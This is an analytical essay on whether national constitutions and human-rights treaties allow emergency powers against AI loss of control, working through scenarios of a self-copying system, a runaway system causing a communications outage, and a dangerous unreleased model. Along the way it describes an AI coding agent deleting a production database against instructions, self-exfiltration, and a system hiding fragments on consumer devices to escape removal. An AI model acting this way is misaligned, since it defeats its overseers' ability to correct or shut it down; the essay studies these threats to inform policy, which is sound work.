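People can lose control of an AI system without much harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) say in the Apollo Research playbook that loss of control, as the EU Code of Practice defines it, has arguably happened already. One of their examples is an AI coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. That would not count as a national emergency, so the legal question depends on how serious the loss of control is.

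The playbook grades incidents by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic losses. They adjusted for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which used it to classify cyberattacks on data as national-level events. The assessment set the threshold at only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Using that lower figure would have moved many incidents into the more serious category.

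B2 would probably be bounded loss of control, at least in a large economy, because a country without telephones or internet loses money quickly. B1 is hard to classify because it has harmed no one, which suggests a deviation, but it resists removal and so may not be easy to contain. The scale handles this combination poorly because it uses a single estimate of economic loss for both severity and persistence. It also has little evidence behind it for small incidents. In the 130 works reviewed, only 12 passages described a scenario concretely enough to estimate the economic loss, and the lowest estimate was about $30 billion.

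Somani and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. B2 clearly meets this definition, and B1 does too if the copying itself counts as such a consequence.

Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they call for:

- Class 0: responders can stop the system without restricting more than a single data centre.
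- Class 1: they must shut down computing clusters or parts of the network.
- Class 2: they must shut down power or other critical infrastructure, despite the enormous harm this would cause.

B2 looks like Class 1. B1 falls outside Gruetzemacher's definition unless regaining control would be extremely costly. If the system is very capable, B1 might be in what the paper calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a system has escaped but still depends on servers that people can identify. Responders have the best chance of stopping the system during this period, but it is also when the government has the least harm to cite as evidence of an emergency.

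### Why clauses about enemies fit badly

War, invasion and rebellion all involve people. A state or an organised group fights a war, and rebels reject a government's authority. An AI system that nobody directs fits neither description. For the same reason, B2 would be hard to classify as an armed attack.

The powers that come with these clauses are also poorly suited to an AI crisis. Internment, military courts and curfews restrict people, but they don't remove a program from a server. Wars and rebellions can also end with a surrender or a ceasefire, which gives a government a clear time to hand back its powers, while a runaway AI system offers no equivalent.

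A government might reply that courts sometimes interpret old terms broadly to cover new dangers. German judges, for instance, have accepted that a deliberate plane crash can be an "accident". But calling software's actions a "rebellion" would stretch the word further, because there would be no rebels. The argument would be stronger if people were knowingly helping the system, for example by renting servers for it, but then those people would be the rebels.

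### Four disaster clauses

Disaster clauses avoid this problem because floods and earthquakes have no enemy behind them either. Their wording varies a good deal, however.

| Clause | Key wording | Does it cover B1? | Does it cover B2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Article 35 | "natural disaster" or "especially grave accident" | Only if major damage is nearly certain | Yes |
| Spain, 1981 law, Article 4 | "accidents of great magnitude" | No | Probably |
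| France, 1955 law, Article 1 | "public calamity" | No | Arguably, if lives are in danger |
| North Macedonia, Article 125 | "major natural disasters or epidemics" | No | No |

#### Germany

Article 35 of the Basic Law lets a region hit by a natural disaster or an especially grave accident call in police from other regions, the federal police and the armed forces, but it does not suspend any rights. If the danger extends beyond one region, the federal government can send troops without waiting for a request.

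In a case about a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked aircraft, the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) defined an especially grave accident as major damage that particularly affects the public and results from "human wrongdoing or technical deficiencies". Its examples include a nuclear accident and a power failure that affects essential services. The court also included deliberate damage, because the clause is meant to make disaster relief effective.

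B2 is close to the example of the power failure. A system that its operators cannot switch off has a serious defect by any ordinary standard, and it would be odd for the clause to cover both sabotage and mechanical failure but nothing in between. The best argument against including B2 seems strained. It is that the judges insist on following the constitution's wording strictly when the government wants to use troops at home, and an AI system might be working just as its training shaped it, so that nothing is technically deficient and its developer might have done nothing wrong.

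According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the damage does not have to have happened yet. It is enough that a disaster will almost certainly follow soon if nobody intervenes. The German armed forces' web page *Article 35 (2), second sentence of the Basic Law* is narrower and describes grave accidents as events "that have already started". The court's reading takes precedence, but it does not help much in B1, where there is no evidence that major damage is nearly certain.

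The 2006 judgment also limited troops sent under this clause to the kinds of weapons the regional police may use. AFP's *Germany allows domestic military ops, ending taboo* (2012) reports that the court later relaxed this limit, but only for "states of emergency of catastrophic proportions". A region could therefore borrow military computer specialists fairly easily, but troops could use military weapons to blow up a data centre only in an emergency of that scale.

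#### Spain

Article 4 of Spain's law on states of alarm, exception and siege, *Ley Orgánica 4/1981, de 1 de junio* (BOE, 1981), allows a state of alarm for public calamities "such as earthquakes, floods, urban and forest fires or accidents of great magnitude". It also lists health crises, shortages of basic necessities and the paralysis of essential public services. The official text shows that parliament has never amended the law.

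The ground about public services seems to fit B2, but it applies only if the constitutional guarantees for essential services during labour disputes have failed and one of the article's other grounds is also present. A software failure that stopped the telephones would not meet those conditions by itself, so the government would have to call it a calamity or an accident.

That argument would probably succeed. The words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, and an accident need not have a natural cause. An influential Spanish classification treats these events as calamities of natural or technical origin. Opponents could respond that the listed events mostly cause physical destruction, and that B2 is a continuing course of behaviour rather than a single mishap. But a leak at a chemical plant can also continue for days, and people would still call it an accident.

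B1 does not qualify, because Article 4 requires that a serious disruption of normal life has occurred. Article 1 also requires that the authorities' ordinary powers be insufficient to maintain normality.

The declaration would help in B2. Article 11 lets the authorities requisition goods and temporarily occupy business premises of any kind, so officials could take over a data centre and turn off the machines. The article excludes private homes. To search those without a judge's permission, the government would need the more serious state of exception, which the lower house of parliament must authorise. That state too can be declared without a human enemy, when essential public services are so gravely disrupted that ordinary powers cannot restore them.

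#### France

France's 1955 law allows a state of emergency either for imminent danger from serious breaches of public order or for events that "by their nature and gravity" amount to a public calamity (*calamité publique*). The version on Légifrance, the government's legal database, does not define "public calamity" (*Loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955 relative à l'état d'urgence*, 1955).

When members of parliament debated writing the state of emergency into the constitution in 2016, they noticed that the scope of "public calamity" was unclear. Raimbourg (2016), in *Amendement n° 159 (Rect)*, observed that the government's examples in 1955 were forest fires, floods and earthquakes, which left open whether the term covered nuclear, chemical or health disasters. The amendment would have settled the question by referring to "major damage" to people, property or the environment. Tourret and Schwartzenberg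 (2016), in *Amendement n° CL24*, read the existing term more narrowly, as essentially an exceptional natural event, such as a tsunami or a falling meteorite.

Both amendments were withdrawn, and neither explanation binds a court. The broad reading is probably better, because the law refers to an event's nature and gravity and does not mention its origin. A judge who excluded B2 because it was man-made would also have to exclude a nuclear meltdown. But "calamity" is a strong word, so a communications failure would have to endanger lives, not merely cost money, to qualify.

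B1, in which a program copies itself, is not a calamity on any reading. Raimbourg describes the calamity ground as a way to organise urgent relief, whereas the imminent-danger ground is preventive. The imminent-danger ground would not apply either, because it requires serious breaches of public order and the program has not caused any.

Even in B2, most of the powers would be poorly suited to a runaway AI system. The minister can confine a person to a home address, and the police can search a place and copy the data on its computers, but both powers require serious reasons to think that a person's behaviour threatens public order. For a search, that person must also frequent the place, and a data centre that hosts a runaway AI system might have no such person in it. The power to requisition property, which the law also provides, would be more useful.

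#### North Macedonia

Article 125 does not list technological failures. The best argument that it covers B2 is that "epidemics" could include a program that copies itself, since such a program spreads somewhat like a disease and people already speak of computer viruses. A court would be unlikely to accept a metaphor as a ground for emergency powers, particularly when the clause lists only two grounds.

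B2 might lead to an emergency indirectly. If the loss of communications stopped a water company from warning people about contamination, an epidemic could follow, which Article 125 would cover. The government could then use its powers to deal with the disease, but it would have to show that taking control of servers was a way of dealing with it.

### The precedent of COVID-19

During the pandemic, many governments had to fit a new crisis into existing laws. This was easy in some countries, such as Spain and North Macedonia, because Spain's law and North Macedonia's constitution both mention epidemics. In May 2020, North Macedonia's president relied on Article 125 for a 14-day emergency over the coronavirus (Official Gazette of the Republic of North Macedonia, 2020).

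France avoided the question of what a public calamity is by passing a statute in March 2020 that created a separate state of health emergency. Germany did not declare a constitutional emergency and relied mainly on its Infection Protection Act.

These examples suggest that governments would find some legal basis for dealing with B2. In 2020, however, health officials could use existing laws on quarantine and infectious disease. Few countries have similar laws for an escaped AI system, although China's emergency plan mentions AI and legislators elsewhere have proposed shutdown laws. A government without such a law would have more reason to invoke a disaster clause than Germany had in 2020.

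### B1 and B2 under the treaty conditions

B1 fails the treaty test because the danger is neither actual nor imminent. The system is out of control, but it has not harmed anyone, and nothing suggests that it is about to. The case for an emergency would be stronger if investigators found that the system had broken into the controls of the power grid, or had tried to. Without such evidence, a government would have only an apprehension of danger, which is not enough under the Siracusa Principles.

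In B2 the danger is actual and the effects are nationwide. If the outage lasts more than a day or two, it probably also threatens the organised life of the community. People cannot call an ambulance, many shops cannot take card payments, and the authorities have trouble coordinating their response.

An emergency should not require a human enemy. The International Law Association lists "natural or technological disasters" among the situations in which states have declared emergencies. Ecuador derogated from the Covenant after its 2016 earthquake, and Turkey derogated from both the Covenant and the European Convention after its 2023 earthquake. Both did so to keep people from returning to unsafe homes.

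Moldova may be the closest precedent for B2, because its emergency also involved the failure of an essential supply. In January 2022 its parliament declared a state of emergency over a shortage of natural gas, saying the shortage directly affected the security of the state and its citizens. Moldova also derogated from the European Convention. Derogation notices like this one show what governments are willing to claim, but a court might not agree.

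### Could ordinary law switch off the servers?

The most difficult condition in B2 is that normal measures be plainly inadequate, and the answer depends largely on where the copies are.

If the system is running on rented servers in the country, the hosting company can usually close the account under its own contract, without a government order. If the company refuses, or if the copies are on computers that the system has broken into, the authorities will need legal powers.

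Some of those powers already exist. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had a court's permission to delete hackers' code from hundreds of American email servers. Under Britain's Communications Act 2003, a minister can order the regulator to suspend or restrict a network provider's service to protect public safety. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though this may achieve little if the company no longer controls the copies.

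However, police normally need to suspect a crime before a court will issue a search warrant, and most crimes require a human offender. If nobody intended the AI system to break into other computers, a judge might conclude that no one has committed an offence. The FBI's task was also simpler because the code it deleted was not moving between machines. If officials had to apply for a new warrant each time the AI system moved, they might never catch up with it.

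A parliament could close these gaps with an ordinary statute, but in B2 it might have to do so while its members could not telephone one another. The government could then reasonably argue that normal law was inadequate, at least for the first few days.

#### Legal power and practical ability

Officials can do little with a legal power to turn off a server if they do not know where it is. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI systems, starting with the location of the hardware. They consider tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres technically feasible now. But they give their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototypes exist, to chips that report their own location and to ways of monitoring or restricting consumer computers.

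Under the treaty test, ordinary measures are certainly inadequate if they fail because nobody can find the copies of the AI system, but suspending rights would not reveal where the copies are. A court might accept that there was an emergency and still reject the derogation because the exceptional measures would not work any better than ordinary ones.

| Where the copies are | Ordinary route | What emergency powers might add |
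|---|---|---|
| Rented servers at home | The hosting company closes the account | Very little |
| Hacked business computers at home | Court orders to seize machines or delete files | Speed, and authority over many machines at once |
| Personal computers in private homes | Consent or individual search warrants | Searches without a warrant |
| Servers in a cooperative country | A request to that country's authorities | Nothing abroad |
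| Servers in an uncooperative country | Diplomacy | Power to cut network links at home |

Most of these measures would not require a derogation. The European Convention already lets states control the use of property in the general interest, which could cover switching off a company's servers. Disconnecting a whole country from the internet would severely restrict freedom of expression, but the treaties permit proportionate limits on that right too.

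Mass searches of private homes are the most plausible exception. Gruetzemacher describes how a system might split itself into pieces, hide them on thousands of consumer devices, and reassemble itself once the authorities relaxed their measures. Individual warrants would be too slow to find the pieces. But mass searches might fail too, since missing a few devices could be enough to let the system return. The government would also find it hard to say when the emergency was over, because it could never be sure it had found every copy.

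The right to life, which governments cannot suspend, would be the obstacle to the most extreme measures. A Class 2 response could mean cutting power to hospitals and water plants, which would kill people. In the 2006 case, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the authority to shoot hijacked planes out of the sky, partly because using it would have killed innocent passengers. A power cut is different because generators and advance warning could save many patients, but the government would have to show that it had done what it could to protect them.

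#### Copies abroad

An emergency declaration gives a government no authority over servers in another country. If B2's copies are running abroad, neither ordinary domestic law nor emergency powers are adequate.

The quickest solution would be for the foreign hosting company or government to help. Most states would have good reason to help, since a system that disrupts one country's networks could soon disrupt their own. Existing agreements on cybercrime might speed up the request, though they raise the same difficulty as a search warrant if no human has committed a crime.

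If the other state refused, the victim state could disable the servers remotely and plead necessity. Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread incident would require international coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. Neither response depends on whether the victim state has declared an emergency at home.

Emergency powers could still help with defence. The government could order network operators to block traffic from the foreign servers or, as a last resort, cut the country's international connections. It would need emergency powers for this only if telecommunications law did not already allow such orders. In that case, a government with a disaster clause like Spain's might be able to issue them under that clause, while one limited to North Macedonia's Article 125 would have to ask parliament for a new law.

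## Can a jump in AI capability be an emergency before any harm?

In Case C, a company reports that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks and greatly speeds up AI research, but no harm has occurred. The model is dangerous in roughly the way that a warehouse full of explosives is. Such a warehouse can stand for decades without exploding, and ordinary law deals with it through licences and inspections. It becomes an emergency when the building next door catches fire, because the danger is then imminent. The legal difficulty in Case C is deciding what would make the danger from the model imminent.

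### Likely, soon, severe or soon unpreventable

People who call a new AI capability an emergency may mean that harm is likely, that it will come soon, that it would be severe, or that time to prevent it is running out. Any of these can be true of a danger without the others.

| Danger | Likely? | Soon? | Severe? | Is the chance to prevent it closing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hurricane due to reach the coast tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Moderately | Yes |
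| An asteroid certain to hit in sixty years | Yes | No | Extremely | Not yet |
| A terrorist group with the means and the will, but no known plan | Unclear | Possibly any day | Yes | Unclear |
| A dangerous AI model that its developer will publish on Friday | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly | Yes, on Friday |

Imminence is mainly about timing, but likelihood matters too, since hardly anyone would call a one-in-a-million chance of disaster tomorrow an imminent disaster. The treaties address severity in a separate condition, that the emergency must threaten the organised life of the community.

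The treaty tests do not clearly cover situations where the chance to prevent harm is running out, even though this is often the best reason to act fast. The British Civil Contingencies Act suits these situations better because its urgency condition concerns how soon the country needs new rules, not how soon people will be hurt. But the Act also requires an actual or approaching emergency.

### Why Case C might qualify

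The harm could be enormous. Someone could use a model that can break into well-defended networks to cause outages like the one in Case A in many places at once. Faster AI research could also produce more dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control the current ones.

The best legal support comes from the British detention case, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that states need not wait for disaster to strike. An attack using a stolen AI model might come with even less warning than a bomb plot. In the AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took just over five hours, so a government that waited for the first signs of an attack might have less than a working day to respond.

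Prevention may also become impossible before anyone notices the danger. A model is a set of computer files, and once a thief has copied those files, nobody can recall the copies. While the only copies are still on the company's machines, the authorities can demand better security or a halt to further training.

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. If good evidence supported such a warning, a court could hardly call the danger remote.

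The comparison with the detention case is weakest on intent. Al-Qaeda had declared its purpose, but the company's tests in Case C show only that the means to cause harm exist. The government would still need evidence that somebody was likely to misuse the model, or that the model would cause harm by itself.

### Why it might not

Emergencies usually begin with an event, but AI capabilities tend to grow gradually. They are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. If the measurements are imprecise, there may be no particular day on which normal progress became an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing scenarios for government planning. They preferred scenarios with clear trigger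 events or tangible harms, because these make it easier to tell when a crisis has started. The only clear date in Case C is that of the company's report, which might have come a month earlier or later without any change in the danger.

The forecasts are also in dispute. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, and that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Some forecasts now put the risks from advanced AI well above that likelihood threshold. Disagreement alone doesn't defeat a claim of emergency, because European judges give governments some latitude in assessing a danger, and intelligence about terrorism is often uncertain too. But unlike terrorism analysts, who usually disagree about the plans of known people,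 AI forecasters disagree about whether the feared systems will exist in two years or in thirty.

An emergency based on an AI capability would have no clear end, because the capability can't be removed. If the company deleted its model, its researchers would still know how to build another, and a competitor might do so within months. The UN Human Rights Committee expects derogations to be exceptional and temporary, and a permanent technological condition doesn't fit that description. European judges are more tolerant of long emergencies, but the one in Northern Ireland could end when the violence stopped, while an AI capability would remain.

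American experience suggests this worry is realistic. In 1976 a Senate committee was appalled to find four active national emergencies in the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has since counted 50, several of them decades old.

A government could partly answer this objection by declaring an emergency for a limited task, such as protecting the model from theft, and ending it when the task was done. It would then have to explain why it could not complete the task under ordinary law.

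### Why expected harm is not enough

People who want early action often argue that even a small chance of a vast catastrophe matters more than a likely but moderate disaster. This can be a sound guide to what a government should worry about.

Suppose a river has an 80 per cent chance of flooding a town this week and killing fifty people. The expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the death toll, is 40. Suppose also that a new AI capability has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe within ten years that would kill ten million people. The expected number of deaths is then 100,000, or 2,500 times as many.

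These figures are a strong argument for spending more on AI safety than on the river. But they don't make the AI catastrophe imminent, because multiplying probability by harm leaves out timing. If the risk is the same every week for ten years, the chance of catastrophe this week is about 1 in 52,000, while the flood will probably happen this week.

Emergency powers are meant for dangers that ordinary lawmaking is too slow to address. The flood is one, because a law passed in ten weeks would come too late to help anyone in the town. If parliament took ten weeks to pass a law on AI, about 98 per cent of the ten-year risk would still lie ahead. A single week's share of that risk still comes to about 192 expected deaths, nearly five times the figure for the flood. That is a good reason for parliament to hurry, but it does not justify ministers bypassing parliament.

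A test based on expected harm would also exclude very little. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all meet it permanently, because a large enough death toll makes the expected harm high even when the event is very unlikely. A government with weak evidence could assume a worse catastrophe, and a court would have no way to check the assumption. The Siracusa Principles rule out this reasoning when they reject measures based merely on an apprehension of potential danger.

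The answer is less clear if the risk changes from week to week. Suppose the developer plans to publish the model on Friday and most of the danger comes from publication. A law passed in ten weeks would then be too late, even if the first deaths were years away. A sympathetic court might treat the irreversible release as the dangerous event, which would make the danger imminent. A stricter court would say that the treaty tests require the danger itself to be imminent, and that having one last chance to prevent it is not enough. It might also ask why the government couldn't seek an injunction or an urgent statute, though few parliaments could pass a law by Friday.

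### Faster AI research at Anthropic

Part of Case C has already happened, at least to some extent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent more than eleven weeks there, held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data.

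METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and it got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

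Some readers of the assessment drew alarming conclusions. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lawyers on either side could cite that underestimate, as evidence that forecasts are unreliable or that they may predict too little progress.

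METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) may be the more useful document for the law of emergencies. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A capability can therefore be serious enough for a warning while the present danger remains low.

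Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A company can sensibly base a warning system on expectations because a false alarm does relatively little harm, but a government that wants to suspend rights needs evidence of a danger that exists now or could strike at any time.

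METR's figures make Case C more realistic and suggest that more dangerous systems could arrive sooner than many people had assumed. But the figures measure a rate of improvement and do not show who might be harmed, how, or in which month.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

Other evidence comes from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

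OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

These reports come closer to showing an imminent danger than METR's figures, because they concern the control of existing systems. Mills also attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. If that is correct, unreleased models have already caused trouble outside the laboratory, and a government could cite the hack as evidence of what they can do.

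Still, the sources were anonymous and disagreed about whether the problem could be solved. They mainly feared a release, which the companies had not yet decided on. A government would have good reason to send inspectors and ask for the test records, but not yet to derogate from a treaty. If the inspectors found that a model kept breaking out and that its developer could not stop it, the facts would be closer to Case B than to Case C.

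### Weaknesses in cryptography

The closest real parallel to Case C came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithms and did not publish their methods. As in Case C, private companies had discovered a dangerous capability in their own models before anyone was known to have used it for harm.

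The US government had already responded without declaring an emergency. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged their operators to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Post-quantum methods use different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses did not affect the US standards for them. British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster switch, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years but moved their date up to the first half of 2027.

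The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. The two statements are compatible if the first is about severity and the second about timing and reach.

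Time to prevent harm was still running out. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported the NSA's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications. They could store the messages and read them once they had a working attack, so each month of delay could expose secrets that no later upgrade would protect. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today might be impossible to secure later. Officials could therefore reasonably demand immediate action while denying an immediate threat.

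This response is a useful precedent, but the case was easy because a replacement already existed, the findings were secret, and advice was enough to start the work. In Case C, the model can defeat many kinds of network defence, so there might be no equivalent replacement. If the methods for breaking the cryptography had leaked before banks and hospitals could switch, the government might have needed to order some of them to disconnect. Even then, it would have needed emergency powers only if existing law did not allow such orders.

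### Calls for an early declaration

Senator Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, the day of the NSA's warning. He said leading experts thought AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). He accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry", as Giella reported.

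The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency. Sanders wanted Congress to pass his bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and was not asking for emergency powers. According to Gioino, he plans to bring the bill back in January, when his Democratic allies will control both chambers. Precaution is a good reason for a legislature to pass a law, since it does not have to prove that a danger is imminent before regulating it, but a much weaker reason for ministers or a president to act without a law.

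A president who agreed with Sanders could declare an emergency, because the National Emergencies Act does not require an imminent threat. Past practice was stricter than the law. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) describes five earlier declarations that did not use the 1977 economic powers. All responded to sudden, unexpected events, such as Hurricane Katrina, that at least arguably required immediate action. President Trump departed from this practice in 2019 when he declared an emergency over the border wall, saying, "I didn't need to do this." A declaration over Case C could therefore be valid under American law without satisfying the treaty test.

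#### The 1939 analogy

*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in 2023, argued for such a declaration. It cited an estimate in The Economist of a 5 per cent chance that AI would exterminate the human race. It compared this with a 5 per cent chance of being killed while crossing a road, which would make many people refuse to cross. It also compared scientists' warnings about AI with Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, six years before the first atomic bombs.

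Its proposal was milder than the comparison suggests. The president would appoint non-voting directors to the boards of AI companies. They would have access to all internal documents about AI development, report on risks to national security, and have some say in whether projects were compatible with national security. The order would expire after a year unless renewed. The declaration would help the government decide when a pause was necessary.

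The comparison with the road assumes that the danger from AI is imminent, which is the point to be proved. A pedestrian faces the whole 5 per cent risk in the next few seconds, whereas the estimate for AI had no date. The analogy with 1939 is better, because it allows for a danger that may be years away and relies on the long time needed to prepare. But Roosevelt's first response to Einstein's letter was to set up a small advisory committee, which did not require emergency powers. Access to company documents is a sensible aim when the facts are uncertain, and Congress could grant it by statute.

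The article also addressed a likely challenge based on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. It argued that the steel industry had not been developing a potential threat to the state's existence, and that its own plan left the AI companies in private hands. The second point has some merit. The first is weaker, because the ruling was based on the president's lack of authority, not on what the mills produced.

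#### Frazier's objection

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a Cato Institute article from October 2026, Frazier objected to acting this early, warning that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency occurs. A few days later, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier argued that it remained dangerously unclear who would use proposed AI "kill switches", what they would shut off and when this would be justified.

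The concern is reasonable in the United States, where an emergency declaration gives the president access to far more than the power it was meant to obtain. Healy's *Restoring congressional oversight over emergency powers* cites research that found more than 130 statutory powers available to a president in a national emergency, most of which require little more than a signature. A declaration meant to allow the inspection of one AI company could therefore make many unrelated powers available, although the president would have to specify which to use.

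But Frazier's objection leaves a practical problem, because if an AI system could cause irreversible harm within hours, a rule that forbids exceptional action until the harm begins would sometimes delay it until too late. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by giving officials a narrow power in advance, such as ordering a temporary halt to a particular model, subject to quick review by a judge. Officials could then act without having to claim that an emergency already existed.

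### What would make the danger in Case C imminent?

Case C as described does not meet the treaty threshold. The possible harm is severe enough, but the government has no evidence that it is imminent and would struggle to show that ordinary powers were inadequate. Most of the national laws would give the same answer. Spain's state of alarm requires a disruption that has already happened, and Germany's disaster clause requires near certainty of major damage. Germany's state of tension can begin before an attack, but it is meant for a looming armed conflict.

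The British Act defines an emergency more broadly and sets no minimum probability of harm. A model that could disable hospitals or payment systems might therefore count as a "situation" that threatens serious damage to human welfare. Ministers would still have to show that new rules were urgently needed.

More evidence could change the answer on imminence under the treaties, as these variations show.

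| Change to Case C | Is the danger imminent? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators find a hostile group copying the model | Probably | A group with a motive may soon have the means, and could attack without warning |
| The model tries to break into the power grid's controls | Probably | There is now evidence of a specific harm that could begin at any time |
| The developer will publish the model on Friday | Uncertain | The chance of prevention is closing, but the harm may come much later |
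| A second company reports the same capability | No | Misuse becomes more likely, but there is still no sign of an attack |
| Experts double their estimate of the eventual deaths | No | The estimate concerns severity, not timing |

The theft would be the clearest case for emergency action, but the government might not need to suspend any rights. It would want to arrest the thieves, warn the operators of important networks and perhaps order some of them to disconnect for a few days. Ordinary criminal law covers the arrests, and the other steps would probably not require a derogation either. A derogation would be easier to defend if the thieves had already passed the model to many others and the police could not find them all in time.

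## Could unrest or economic damage caused by AI be an emergency?

In Cases A, B and C, the danger comes from what an AI system does or might do. AI could also cause an emergency indirectly, for example if job losses set off riots, trading software caused a market crash, or fake recordings convinced voters that officials had stolen an election. The government would then have to show that the consequences met a trigger, and the law would mostly treat them like riots or crashes with any other cause.

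### Unrest clauses

#### Germany

Germany's main clause on internal disturbances is Article 91 of the Basic Law. It applies when the federation or one of its regions faces an imminent danger to its existence or to its "free democratic basic order" (Constitute Project, English translation, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, 1949). The Federal Constitutional Court takes this phrase to mean human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

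The article does not mention causes. If unemployed workers stormed a regional parliament, the danger would be the same whether they had lost their jobs to AI or to a recession. But the threshold is high, and several nights of looting would probably not endanger the state's existence or its democratic order.

Article 91 grants modest powers and does not itself suspend any rights. A region can call in police from other regions and from the federal government. If the region is unwilling or unable to deal with the danger, the federal government can take command of the police, but it must give up command if the Bundesrat demands this.

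Article 9 of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law*, as later amended, bars the authorities from directing emergency measures under Article 91 against industrial disputes over working and economic conditions. This would probably protect a union that went on strike because an employer was replacing its members with AI, even if the strike was very disruptive.

#### Spain

The state of exception in Spain's 1981 law is more powerful. Article 13, as published in the official gazette (BOE), covers grave disruption to citizens' exercise of their rights, democratic institutions, essential public services or "any other aspect of public order". The disruption must be too serious for ordinary powers to restore order.

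To declare a state of exception, Spain's government must ask parliament for permission and list the rights it wants to suspend. If parliament agrees, the government can ban demonstrations and strikes, and detain people for up to ten days if it has good reason to suspect that they will cause disorder. Spanish authorities could therefore ban a strike over AI that German authorities could not target under Article 91 of Germany's constitution. The state of exception lasts at most 30 days unless parliament extends it.

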